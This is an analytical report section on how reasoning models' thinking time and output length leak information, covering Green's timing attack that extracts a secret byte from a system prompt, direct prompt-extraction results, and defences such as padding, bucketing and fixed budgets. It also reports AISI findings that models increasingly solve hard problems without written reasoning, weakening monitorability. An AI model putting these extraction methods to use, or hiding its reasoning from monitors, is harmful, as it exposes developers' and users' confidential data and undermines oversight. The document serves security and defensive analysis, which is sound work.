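OpenAI's models also have named effort levels, which run from "none" to "max" on the models that support them all. These levels are only guidance, and at any level the model uses fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones.

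Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives the most detailed description of how the model decides whether to think. For each request, Claude considers how complex the input is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. It may answer a simple factual question without thinking. At "low" effort it skips thinking on simple tasks, and at "medium" it may do so. At "high", the default, it almost always thinks, and at the two higher levels it always does.

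At low and medium effort, this lets an eavesdropper tell whether a request triggered thinking, because only those requests are followed by a noticeable silence. At high effort, a silence follows nearly every request, so the eavesdropper has to judge its length. A developer who lowers the effort to save money could therefore make hard requests easier to pick out, but no one has published measurements of this.

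A service can also choose between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Routing can change the time per token as well as the number of tokens, which gives an eavesdropper two clues to which model answered.

A fixed effort level reveals nothing about individual requests. But OpenAI now lets developers raise the effort partway through a conversation for difficult work and lower it for routine follow-ups. Anthropic suggests that an agent's software could add "Please think hard before responding" to planning steps and an instruction to answer directly to routine confirmations. In both cases, the developer's rule makes thinking time depend on the kind of step the user has reached. Anyone who can write part of the prompt can also deliberately lengthen the reasoning.

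Thinking time is the same for every request only when thinking is turned off, and the strongest models no longer have that setting. Thinking cannot be turned off in Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Harder decisions take more reasoning

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) measured how much longer models think about hard cases, using a task with no correct answer. Davidson made 210,000 artificial social media posts that varied in the slur they used, if any, and in details such as topic, author and number of likes. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs.

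Choosing between two posts is easy when only one contains a racist slur, but when both contain the same slur, the judge has to weigh the other details. People took about 31% longer on pairs with the same slur than on other pairs. The models also used more reasoning tokens on those pairs, from 51% more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from Alibaba.

Some contrasts were much larger. Qwen used about eleven times as many tokens on pairs in which neither post had any slur as on pairs in which only one post had a racist slur.

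Davidson also compared the length of the models' reasoning with the time people took. For single decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 after averaging over all pairs with the same combination of slurs. Much of the noise in single decisions came from the people, who read at different speeds and sometimes lost concentration. An eavesdropper times only the model, so the low figure doesn't mean that reasoning length is a weak signal of difficulty.

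The separation between the two kinds of pair is a better guide. Gemini averaged 898 reasoning tokens per decision, with a standard deviation of 420. If the logarithms of its lengths are roughly normally distributed, a 51% increase is a separation of about 0.9 standard deviations. If both kinds of pair were equally common, an observer who knew the exact count could then tell a same-slur pair from a different-slur pair about 68% of the time, nearly the same as in the loan example.

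Thinking time may also reveal that a decision was close. A model chose the same post as the human judge 75% to 95% of the time on the fifth of pairs where it reasoned least, but only 51% to 63% of the time on the fifth where it reasoned most. Guessing would give 50%. If an insurer uses such a model to assess claims, a long delay could mean that the claim was borderline, which might be useful to the claimant's lawyer.

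A bare "yes" or "no" therefore offers less protection when it comes from a reasoning model, because the pause before the answer depends on the case. Davidson's experiment doesn't address whether the pause differs between "yes" and "no". The pause would differ if, for example, the model checked more evidence before calling a claim fraudulent.

### Predicting the reasoning from the question

Providers bill for reasoning tokens that customers can't see, so a dishonest provider could inflate the count. Wang and colleagues' system, PALACE, estimates the hidden count from the prompt and the answer, so the customer can compare the estimate with the bill.

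PALACE begins with a small language model of 1 to 3 billion parameters and trains it on general questions with known reasoning lengths. It then trains a separate add-on for each subject by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes predictions and receives a score for each:

score = 1 − |predicted tokens − true tokens| ÷ true tokens, or 0 if this is negative

A prediction of 900 tokens for a true count of 1,000 scores 0.9. When a customer submits a prompt and answer, a small classifier sorts them by subject and selects the add-on.

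The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, code and medicine, and from a smaller model based on it for general questions. Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true count. For comparison, they trained a simple neural network that received only the lengths of the prompt and answer. The table gives PALACE's results with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with the lengths that cut off roughly the lowest and highest fifths in each subject:

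| Subject | Lowest fifth, tokens | Highest fifth, tokens | Correct from lengths alone | Correct with PALACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | under 500 | over 1,100 | 67.9% | 88.4% |
| Medicine | under 500 | over 1,200 | 45.0% | 59.7% |
| Mathematics | under 2,000 | over 10,000 | 27.1% | 63.8% |
| Code | under 2,000 | over 8,000 | 45.0% | 58.4% |

The lengths for general questions vary so little that guessing 750 tokens every time would be right for roughly half of them, which makes the 88.4% less impressive. Mathematics is the better test. Reading the text of mathematics questions more than doubled the share of correct predictions, so the amount of reasoning clearly depends on what the question asks, not just its length.

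An eavesdropper knows roughly how long the model reasoned and wants to learn about the question. About four in five medical questions took fewer than 1,200 tokens, and about four in five mathematics problems took more than 2,000. An observer who knew the token count could set a threshold anywhere between those figures and tell the two subjects apart at least about 80% of the time. The same model produced both sets of reasoning, so differences between models don't explain the gap.

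The same observer would struggle to tell medicine from general questions, or mathematics from code, because their lengths overlap almost completely. Much of the difference in length between subjects probably comes from difficulty. Finding 15% of 80 is also mathematics, but the model should need far fewer than 2,000 tokens for it.

### Repeated runs and languages

Even with the full text of the question and answer, PALACE's estimates for mathematics were off by more than a third about 36% of the time. Some of this error comes from the predictor, and some may be chance, because a model can reason differently each time it solves the same problem. The mathematics data include two to four attempts at each problem, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much their lengths varied. Davidson's figures come from one judgment per pair.

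This gap in the data matters little for separating easy requests from hard ones, because the spread in length over many requests, each seen once, already includes the variation between runs. It matters more to an eavesdropper who wants to recognise one particular question. A pause long enough to generate 2,600 tokens rules out most other questions if repeated runs differ by only 5%, but far fewer if they differ by 50%.

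Neither study compared languages. If a model reasons in the user's language, the tokenizer differences described earlier would also affect thinking time, and a Khmer speaker would wait longer than an English speaker for the same reasoning. If the model reasons in English regardless of the user's language, most of that difference would disappear.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Accuracy depends on the guessing rule as well as on the leak. Mutual information measures the leak itself, as the average amount by which learning the token count reduces an observer's uncertainty about the secret. For a secret S and a token count N, it is

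I(S; N) = Σ p(s, n) × log₂ [p(s, n) ÷ (p(s) × p(n))]

where the sum runs over every combination of a secret s and a count n, p(s, n) is the probability that both occur together, and p(s) and p(n) are their separate probabilities. If the count has nothing to do with the secret, p(s, n) equals p(s) × p(n), every logarithm is zero and so is the total. If the count always gives the secret away, the mutual information equals the observer's whole initial uncertainty. That is 1 bit for a secret with two equally likely values, but only about 0.08 bits for one that is true of one request in a hundred, because the observer could already guess "no" and nearly always be right.

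If the secret affects the response time only through the token count, the time can't contain more information about the secret than the count does, and timing noise can only reduce that information.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a service receives easy and hard requests equally often. The number of reasoning tokens is log-normal for both, with a median of 400 for easy requests and 4,000 for hard ones. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.8 for both, so about two-thirds of easy requests use between 180 and 890 tokens, and about two-thirds of hard ones use between 1,800 and 8,900.

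Because the logarithms are normally distributed, the separation formula works on them:

separation = ln(4,000 ÷ 400) ÷ 0.8 = 2.3 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.9

The best dividing line is halfway between the two medians on the logarithmic scale, at about 1,265 tokens. An observer who calls everything above it hard and everything below it easy is right about 92.5% of the time. The mutual information between token count and difficulty is about 0.73 bits out of a possible 1.

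### Why a cap barely helps

If the provider stops all reasoning at 1,000 tokens, below the observer's dividing line, hard requests can no longer stand out by running to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. But about 96% of them reach the cap, compared with about 13% of the easy ones, so the observer can label every request that reaches the cap hard and the rest easy. This rule classifies about 91.6% of requests correctly, only slightly less than before.

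The mutual information falls somewhat more, from 0.73 to about 0.63 bits. Without a cap, an observer who sees 8,000 tokens can be almost certain that the request was hard. A cap makes that request look the same as an easy one that happened to run long, so the observer still guesses that it was hard, but with less confidence.

A much lower cap does hide the difference, because most easy requests reach it too:

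| Limit on reasoning | Easy requests that reach it | Hard requests that reach it | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | none | 92.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 12.6% | 95.8% | 91.6% |
| 400 tokens | 50.0% | 99.8% | 74.9% |
| 200 tokens | 80.7% | nearly all | 59.7% |
| Same thinking time for every request | not applicable | not applicable | 50.0% |

By that point the model can hardly reason at all. OpenAI recommends that developers new to its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. It also warns that a request may reach its output limit before the model has written anything visible. An eavesdropper would easily recognise the resulting pause of a familiar length followed by almost no output.

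A cap above the dividing line doesn't lower the observer's accuracy. Google's automatic limit of 8,192 tokens would cut short about 18% of the hard requests in this example, but the observer would already have classified them all as hard.

Giving every request the same thinking time removes the signal completely, as long as the answers themselves don't differ in length.

### When a wider range of lengths helps an observer

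Dynamic budgets let a model spend ten tokens on one request and 50,000 on another. This wider range does not necessarily leak more information than a narrower one would.

Multiplying every length in the example by ten raises the medians to 4,000 and 40,000. The range becomes ten times as wide, but the ratio between the medians and the spread of the logarithms stay the same. So the separation is still 2.9, and an observer with exact counts is still right 92.5% of the time.

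If the medians keep their original values but the spread of the logarithms doubles to 1.6, one in forty hard requests takes more than about 92,000 tokens, up from about 19,000. In this case the wider range protects the user, because easy and hard requests also overlap more. The separation halves to 1.4, and the observer is right only about 76% of the time.

Davidson's models show something similar. Qwen's reasoning length increased by 306% on hard pairs, six times Gemini's 51%, but its lengths also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 2,573 tokens around an average of 2,101. By the same rough method as before, the separation is about 1.5 for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemini, so an observer would be right about 77% of the time for Qwen and 68% for Gemini. The estimate for Qwen is less reliable because its lengths had two peaks instead of one. Five of the six models had lengths that didn't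 fit a single peak, with short reasoning when the slurs were far apart in offensiveness and long reasoning when they were close.

A wider range also helps an observer because timing errors matter less. At 50 tokens a second, the median easy request in the original example takes 8 seconds of thinking and the median hard one takes 80, with the dividing line at about 25. An unexpected 3-second queue delay will seldom change the observer's guess. If every request used a tenth as many thinking tokens, the medians would be 0.8 and 8 seconds and the dividing line would be at 2.5, so the same delay would make every easy request look hard.

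Uncertainty about the server's speed also matters less. In the loan example, the variation that Bian and colleagues measured on GPT-4o over five days lowered the observer's accuracy by ten percentage points. Here it would lower accuracy only from 92.5% to about 91%, because a server running a third slower than usual can't make 400 tokens take as long as 4,000.

A model that chooses its own thinking time probably reveals more about a prompt's difficulty than one that doesn't think at all, and its signal is easier to detect through network noise. It probably reveals only a little more than a model with a token budget, because the budget only sets a maximum and the model already chooses how much of it to use. No one has measured either difference on a hosted service.

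### Solving hard problems without writing anything down

All of this assumes that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, which is becoming less true. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Written reasoning matters to overseers because developers often use one AI system to check another by reading its actions and reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

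AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier models.

Each token takes roughly the same time to generate, so a hard problem that the model solves without writing out its reasoning adds almost nothing to the response time. An eavesdropper can't tell it from a simple problem.

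The test measures what a model can do without written reasoning, but not how often it skips that reasoning in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept an effort level of "none", and it may still think for a long time about a problem it could have solved without writing out its reasoning. Users also tend to bring harder problems to better models. But an eavesdropper would still have to update their profiles, because a question that took last year's model a minute of thinking may take this year's model a few seconds.

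If the median for hard requests in the example fell from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 and nothing else changed, the separation would drop from 2.9 to about 1.1, and the observer's accuracy would drop from 92.5% to about 72%.

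## Can a user read hidden instructions from a model's thinking time?

A user can sometimes learn a secret in an application's system prompt by asking the model to think briefly if the secret has one value and at length if it has another. The answer can be the same in both cases, so that only the thinking time reveals the value. Matthew Green showed this in May 2026, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, with a secret he had planted himself.

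An active attacker writes the request and can choose two tasks that need very different amounts of reasoning. An eavesdropper can only observe other people's requests, and some secrets in them barely affect how long the model reasons. In the previous section's example, easy and hard requests had medians of 400 and 4,000 reasoning tokens, and an observer could tell them apart 92.5% of the time. If the attacker replaces the hard request with a task whose median is 16,000 tokens, and the spread of the logarithms of the token counts stays the same, the observer's accuracy rises to 98.9%. The attacker can also repeat the request as often as the service allows.

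Carlini and Nasr tested an attack that combines the two roles, in which the attacker adds text to another person's prompt and then watches the encrypted traffic. They combined each of 1,000 possible prompts with each of 100 extra instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and trained a classifier for each instruction. Each instruction changes the timing differently, so repeating the prompt with a new instruction gives the attacker more evidence about it. Twenty queries were enough when the researchers ignored network delay. But the attacker needs a list of possible prompts and a way to make the victim send the same one repeatedly. The attack also uses the intervals between packets, while Green's needs only the total delay.

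### Blind SQL injection

Attackers have long used a similar trick on websites, called time-based blind SQL injection after SQL, the language of the database commands involved. Many sites build these commands partly from what a visitor types. If a site does this carelessly, a visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. The page may never display the result, but the visitor can tell the database to pause if some condition is true. *MasterKey* (2023), a paper about getting around chatbots' safety rules, gives the example of testing whether the database's version number starts with 5. If the page loads slowly, it does, and the visitor can then test the next character.

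A database evaluates the condition exactly and pauses for as long as the command specifies. A language model may misread the secret, refuse the request or find a shortcut through the long task, so the attacker has to repeat each question.

SQL injection also has a reliable fix, which is to send the visitor's text separately from the command so that the database never treats it as code. Language models have no equivalent. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that a model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one stream of text and has to infer which parts to trust.

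### Green's secret byte

Green put a secret byte (eight bits, in this case 11000101) in an application's instructions and ordered the model never to reveal it to the user. He then asked the model, one bit at a time, to do a simple computation if the bit was 0 or work out a long checksum (a number calculated from a piece of data) if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, so the model could follow the request without breaking its orders.

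Green ran 80 trials, ten for each bit, and the model reasoned longer when the bit was 1. An API customer could see the difference in the size of the encrypted reasoning and in the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI reports. The difference also appeared in the time before the response, which anyone with a chat window can measure. Green expects the timing signal to be detectable through most chat-only interfaces.

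He presents the results as charts without an error rate, so readers can't tell how many trials an attacker would need. He also calls the test absurd because he chose the checksum to make the difference as large as possible, but a real attacker could make the same choice.

The attack works only if the model will reason about something it has to keep out of its answer. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) provides separate evidence that models do this. It examined 629 runs in which AI agents under attack exposed protected data, and in 20.8% of them the data appeared only in the reasoning. Green's attack requires less of the model, which only has to choose a task based on the secret, without writing the secret down.

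If the model ignores the request, it will probably answer quickly, and the attacker will mistake this for a 0. The attacker can check for this by swapping the tasks so that 0 leads to the long one. If the model answers both versions quickly, it isn't following the request.

### How many repetitions an attacker needs

Suppose a single trial reads a bit correctly 90% of the time, and errors in different trials are independent. One trial per bit would recover all eight bits only 43% of the time. The attacker can improve on this by asking about each bit several times and taking the majority. A majority of nine is wrong only if at least five of the nine trials are wrong:

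chance of error = Σ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9 ≈ 0.09%

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials are wrong. The chance of getting all eight bits right is 0.9991⁸, or about 99.3%.

| Trials per bit | Requests for one byte | Chance of getting a bit wrong | Chance of getting the whole byte right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 24 | 2.8% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.86% | 93.4% |
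| 9 | 72 | 0.09% | 99.3% |

If the short task takes 8 seconds and the long one 80, as in the previous section's example, sending 72 requests one after another for Green's byte would take about 53 minutes.

An attacker can use fewer requests by asking about each bit only until one answer is three ahead of the other. This takes an average of 3.7 trials per bit, or about 30 requests for the byte, and gets the whole byte right 98.9% of the time.

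Repeating the trial doesn't help if the model makes the same error each time. For example, a model that counts the bits from the wrong end will give the same wrong answer in every trial. Asking the question in a different way might expose such a mistake.

### Which secrets are short enough

The number of requests grows with the length of the secret. A 16-character code made of capital letters, small letters and digits has 62 possibilities for each character, so six yes-or-no questions can identify one character and 96 can identify the whole code. At nine trials per question, the attacker needs 864 requests, which would take about ten and a half hours at the same speeds. They would get the whole code right about 92% of the time.

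Recovering a full system prompt this way is much less practical. A prompt of 3,000 characters would take about 15,000 questions even if it contained only lowercase letters and spaces. With nine trials per question, that is 135,000 requests, which would take more than two months if sent one after another. An attacker could send requests in parallel or guess whole phrases, but the service would have many chances to notice.

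Small facts are the easiest to extract. Suppose a company's sales chatbot is instructed not to go below a certain price, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. Each question can halve the range, so ten questions (90 requests) are enough to find the price. Five questions (45 requests) would narrow it to a range of about $30. A single question could reveal whether the instructions mention a particular competitor. No one has published a test of this on a real product.

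### Asking for the secret directly

An attacker can get most models to reveal their hidden instructions by talking to them, without timing anything. Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to talk the models into giving up the code, and succeeded with 296 of them. Of the rest, 17 were unusable for the test and 50 kept the secret. A single message asking for a French translation of the instructions was enough for 116 models.

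The 50 models that did not reveal the code include many of the strongest in the test, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as well as GPT-5.5, which Green used in another part of his project. A side channel would be most useful against models like these, which are good at keeping a secret out of their answers. Serpa and colleagues did not measure timing, so their results don't show whether these models would leak the code through the length of their reasoning.

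The researchers noticed a different side channel in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, where differences in how the model refused might let an attacker test guesses about parts of the code. They didn't evaluate this systematically and never recovered the full code from that model.

### Secrets that may not exist

Green knew the secret and could check every reading against it. A real attacker has no such check, and a yes-or-no question always seems to get an answer, even when there is no secret to find.

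He ran into this problem when he tried to extract the instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves might give their models. He concluded that neither company's models have a system prompt when developers use them through the API. But the models would say they had one and invent a plausible text if he pushed them. An attacker timing such a model could spend days reconstructing a prompt the model had made up.

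OpenAI's older o4-mini may be an exception. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model returned text through the API that matched a publicly reported version of its system prompt.

The public ChatGPT and Claude sites have system prompts, but Green didn't try the attack there. It is unclear how well it would work, because the sites may limit how many messages a user can send, and the provider may route a message to a different model or change how long the model thinks. Green's answer to whether the attack could extract the providers' prompts is "maybe".

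### What the companies said and what happened next

Green reported the side channel and a second finding to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes, which pay people for finding security flaws. The second finding was that a user could take encrypted reasoning from one conversation and replay it in another, even from a different account.

According to Green, OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce his report. He sent his scripts, but too late. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in either finding, though it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Green thought this was fine, except that it relied on developers to take the advice.

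No one appears to have published a replication of the timing result since then. In August 2026, Green added a note to his post saying that other researchers had turned it into a working attack, but that attack builds on the replay finding. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues used replayed blocks to recover the text of hidden reasoning in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). The providers acknowledged their report, and the attack stopped working after they submitted it.

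That history makes the replay finding look more serious than it did in May, but it has little bearing on the side channel. A provider can stop replays by tying each encrypted block to one conversation. The side channel would remain because it depends on how long the model reasons, not on how the provider encrypts the result. Green suggests that models might have to check a request against policy before reasoning about it, but notes that this check often takes reasoning too.

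### Is it a vulnerability?

The main argument against calling this a vulnerability is that developers shouldn't put secrets in a system prompt. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes widely used security guidance, warns developers not to treat the prompt as secret or rely on it for security, and tells them to keep passwords and API keys out of it. If a developer follows this advice, an attacker who spends an hour recovering a byte of the prompt learns nothing that needed protection. The provider also can't tell which parts of a prompt the developer considers confidential.

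The attack is also slow, and its dozens of nearly identical requests for pointless arithmetic should be easy to spot. The attacker, or whoever runs the application, has to pay for the reasoning.

Serpa and colleagues advise developers to check a model's output with ordinary software instead of relying on the model itself. In their experiment, a filter that blocks any answer containing the secret code would have stopped the direct captures, at least when the model wrote the code out exactly. The same filter would not stop Green's attack, because the answer doesn't contain the code in any form.

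Some applications also need confidential information in the prompt to work. The sales chatbot can't negotiate down to a minimum price unless that price is in its prompt or the developer leaves the decision to separate software. An application may add documents or customer records that the user has no right to see, and tell the model to use them without quoting them. Leaking these could harm someone other than the developer.

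Anthropic's answer is therefore reasonable for a password a developer carelessly left in a prompt, but less convincing for information the model needs. In both cases, the developer can prevent the leak by giving the model only what the user is allowed to know. Until someone extracts a real secret from a deployed product, Green's result supports that design rule more strongly than it supports the claim that any provider's service has an urgent flaw.

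### Counting broken rules

Users might also learn about hidden instructions through ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. They imagine an application whose system prompt lists rules and whose model explains which ones a piece of text breaks. The explanation is likely to be longer when the text breaks more rules, so a user could use the length of the response to estimate how many were broken.

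This matters most if the application hides the explanation and shows only a verdict, such as "rejected". Suppose the model writes about 30 tokens for each broken rule, with a standard deviation of 10, at 20 milliseconds per token. Each broken rule then adds about 0.6 seconds. If the lengths are independent and normally distributed, a user with exact timing could tell one broken rule from two about 89% of the time, and three from four about 79% of the time. Accuracy drops because the total length varies more when more rules are broken.

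A user could learn more by editing the text and resending it. If deleting one sentence makes the rejection arrive 0.6 seconds sooner, that sentence probably broke a rule. Someone trying to get spam past a filter would find this more useful than the total count. The difference is small compared with the timing noise on some hosted services, so the user would have to send each version several times.

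The count could easily be wrong. Hidden examples also affect the length of explanations, so a single rule with a long example might look like two. A reasoning model might also work through every rule, whether or not the text breaks it. Its thinking time would then depend more on how many rules there are than on how many the text breaks.

*MasterKey* reports the closest experiment, which used response times to infer how chatbots' safeguards worked. A service that checks only the user's message can reject it almost immediately, while one that checks the finished answer has to generate that answer first. A slow rejection therefore suggests that the service withheld something the model had written. As with other refusals, the delay is harder to interpret if the model reasons first.

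## Can a service stop length from revealing secrets, and at what cost?

A service can hide length completely by giving every answer the same duration and size, but then every user waits as long as the slowest answer takes. Measures that add less delay only reduce the differences between answers, and an observer can often still use the differences that remain.

Packet padding adds extra bytes to encrypted messages, so their sizes no longer match the text. But the last message still arrives when the model finishes writing, so an observer can measure how long the answer took.

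### Asking the model for a fixed length

The measure with the least overhead is to tell the model how much to write. Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation", using the median length of three-sentence explanations. They tested this on three classification tasks with a strong length bias, kept the examples that reinforced the bias, and gave the attacker exact token counts. The attack's success fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o but rose slightly on Gemma 2 9B, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

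A length instruction doesn't guarantee the length of the output, because the model has no counter that stops it at 60 words, and the examples in its prompt still show longer explanations for one verdict than for the other. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models often fail to follow length instructions, especially for long texts.

Reasoning length is no easier to control this way. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when told in the prompt to use 256, and 735 when told to use 1,024. The reasoning drifted towards the length the problem needed, which is what an observer wants to measure.

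A model that misses its target length by different amounts for each verdict can still reveal the verdict. Suppose the insurer's model from earlier writes 90 tokens on average for a "yes" and 60 for a "no", with a standard deviation of 30. The separation is 1, and an observer who knows the exact token counts is right 69% of the time. A length instruction might bring the averages to 84 and 76 and the standard deviation down to 4. The gap between the averages shrinks from 30 tokens to 8, but the separation rises to 2 because the lengths vary less, and the observer is right 84% of the time. An observer who relies on timing might still do worse than before, because 8 tokens take only 0.16 seconds at 20 milliseconds each.

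A developer therefore has to test the instruction on the model in use, by profiling the service as an attacker would.

### Making every answer as long as the longest

Software outside the model can enforce equal lengths by holding back answers that finish early and adding bytes to short ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated what this would cost for translation:

| Model | Extra time to match the slowest language | Extra bytes to match the longest language |
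|---|---|---|
| Tower | 93% | 67% |
| M2M100 and MBart50 | about 13% | 108% |

Tower's delay is large because its slowest language, Korean, takes about twice as many tokens as the others. With this delay, a translation that takes one second would take 1.93 seconds on average. The other two models need more extra bytes than Tower because they support Hindi, which has the longest text in bytes.

The service has to equalise both the time and the number of bytes. Equalising only the time leaves the attacker the output-to-input ratio, which alone gave about 70% precision on Tower, and Korean translations still take twice as long if the service equalises only the bytes.

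Equal averages may not be enough either, because the attacker also compares how much the measurements vary. If two languages have the same average but standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the Bhattacharyya distance between them is 0.11 instead of zero, and an attacker with enough requests might still tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues report the costs of making lengths equal, but they don't report results for an attack on a service that does this.

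A service could save time by equalising response times only among similar languages. By Kannekanti and colleagues' counts for Tower's tokenizer, delaying Spanish and German to match French would add at most about 5%. The eavesdropper would still learn that the user's language was one of the three. These languages are already hard to tell apart, so their users have the least need for this protection.

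### Waiting without using the GPU

Holding back a finished answer makes the user wait but needn't use much of the provider's computing power. *Mirage* hides whether a prompt was in the cache by delaying the answer at the gateway, where the service sends text out, while the GPU moves on to other requests. Sun and Xiao do much the same for the stage that processes prompts, and their system kept up to 98% of the throughput of an unprotected one.

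Hiding length is harder. *Mirage* delays every piece of a streamed answer by the same amount, which doesn't change the time between the first piece and the last, so that time still reveals how long the answer is. To hide the length, the service would have to delay the end further.

A service that streams its answers could instead send the real answer at full speed, then send encrypted dummy messages until a fixed time. The user's software would discard the dummies, so the user wouldn't have to wait. An eavesdropper might still learn when the real answer ended if the user replied before the dummies stopped. This method also can't hide the reasoning time before the first word or protect secrets from the user, whose software can detect where the answer ends.

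Delays at the gateway don't stop an attacker on a neighbouring GPU from measuring when the model finishes generating. To hide that, the provider would have to keep the GPU generating unused text.

### Rounding response times

A compromise is to release answers only at a few fixed times, which researchers call bucketing. In the earlier example, easy and hard requests were equally common, with median thinking times of 8 and 80 seconds. Suppose the service stops any request at 900 seconds, which affects about one hard request in 800, and holds each finished answer until the next release time. Ignoring everything except thinking time gives:

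| Release times, in seconds | Average added wait, easy requests | Average added wait, hard requests | Correct guesses | Information left, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | none | none | 92.5% | 0.73 |
| 10, 30, 100, 300, 900 | 10 s | 90 s | 92.0% | 0.68 |
| 30, 900 | 62 s | 694 s | 92.0% | 0.61 |
| 100, 900 | 90 s | 302 s | 69.5% | 0.23 |
| 300, 900 | 289 s | 220 s | 52.5% | 0.03 |
| 900 | 889 s | 790 s | 50.0% | 0 |

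Five release times barely help, because most easy requests are still released at the first two and most hard ones at the last three. Two release times can be just as bad. If they are 30 and 900 seconds, the first is close to the 25-second threshold the observer uses to separate easy requests from hard ones, so hard requests wait more than eleven extra minutes for almost no protection. With 300 and 900 seconds, the observer learns almost nothing, because 95% of hard requests also finish within 300 seconds. The average wait is also shorter, although a question that used to take 8 seconds now takes five minutes.

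Rounding works less well when an attacker can send many requests. Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, analyse a program that compares a password with a guess one bit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The running time reveals how many leading bits are correct, so an attacker can find a 40-bit password in about 40 guesses. If running times are rounded to one of two values, the attacker must guess about 20 bits at a time, which takes up to roughly a million guesses.

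They also prove that two buckets can give no protection. In their counterexample, the attacker names a position in the secret, and the program runs fast if the bit there is 0 and slowly if it is 1. Forty questions reveal a 40-bit secret. Green's experiment with thinking time works the same way. Rounding would stop it only if the short and long tasks finished in the same bucket, and the attacker can avoid this by choosing a longer task.

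Terauchi and Antonopoulos show that rounding gives provable protection if the running time doesn't depend on the attacker's input and the ordinary output is itself secure. A chatbot can hardly meet the first condition, because the user's message affects how long the model reasons and writes.

*Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) gives another example, a program whose timing let an attacker distinguish ten groups of secrets. Rounding to two release times still left at least seven groups distinguishable when the attacker could compare times across many inputs. Predictive mitigation, which sets release times in advance and revises them when a computation overruns, left four groups and made the program 39.9% slower.

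### Equal thinking time

Giving every request the same thinking time wastes a lot of computation because most requests need much less than the hardest ones. *DOVA* (2026), a system that automates research, adjusts its thinking budget to the task. It allows about 1,000 tokens for classification, 4,000 for summaries and 33,000 for reasoning and research. If every task got the largest budget, classification would get about 33 times its usual amount. If every task got the middle setting of 16,000, the hardest tasks would get about half their usual budget.

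Longer thinking doesn't necessarily improve the answers. *DART* (2026) predicts a thinking budget for each question. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B answered 88.2% correctly with DART, using an average of 1,743 thinking tokens. With a limit of 16,000 tokens for every problem, the model answered 85.6% correctly and used an average of 5,343. Only 24 problems reached the limit, so the lengths were still far from equal. Making every problem take as long as 16,000 tokens would multiply DART's average thinking time by about nine.

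Giving every request the same short thinking time has a smaller penalty. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a fixed budget of 512 tokens gave 65.2% accuracy on school mathematics problems. An ideal system that knew the smallest sufficient budget for each solvable problem would have reached 68.2% with an average of 401 tokens. The accuracy gap is only three percentage points, partly because the model couldn't solve 31.8% of the problems with any budget up to 512 tokens.

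A well-chosen limit can preserve most of the accuracy. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared a tuned limit with an adaptive method that set a separate stopping point for each question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The tuned limit lost 0.83 percentage points of accuracy and saved 38.6% of the cost of full reasoning. The adaptive method saved 59.6% but lost 2.59 points.

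A service could therefore set such a limit and hold answers that finish early until the limit is reached. The model wouldn't have to keep thinking about easy questions, so the main drawback would be the wait. Without this delay, the limit would hide little, as in the earlier example of a cap.

Developers often can't hold the thinking time constant through the API, because newer models no longer accept a thinking budget. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud, recommends letting the model decide how much to think. It says this reliably performs better than a fixed budget, but gives no figures.

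A model might not follow a numeric limit on thinking tokens even when the service accepts one. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens through an intermediary service. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens at all three limits, because the intermediary converted each one into an effort level. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls. A developer who wants equal response times has to enforce them with separate software.

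### Checking a request before reasoning about it

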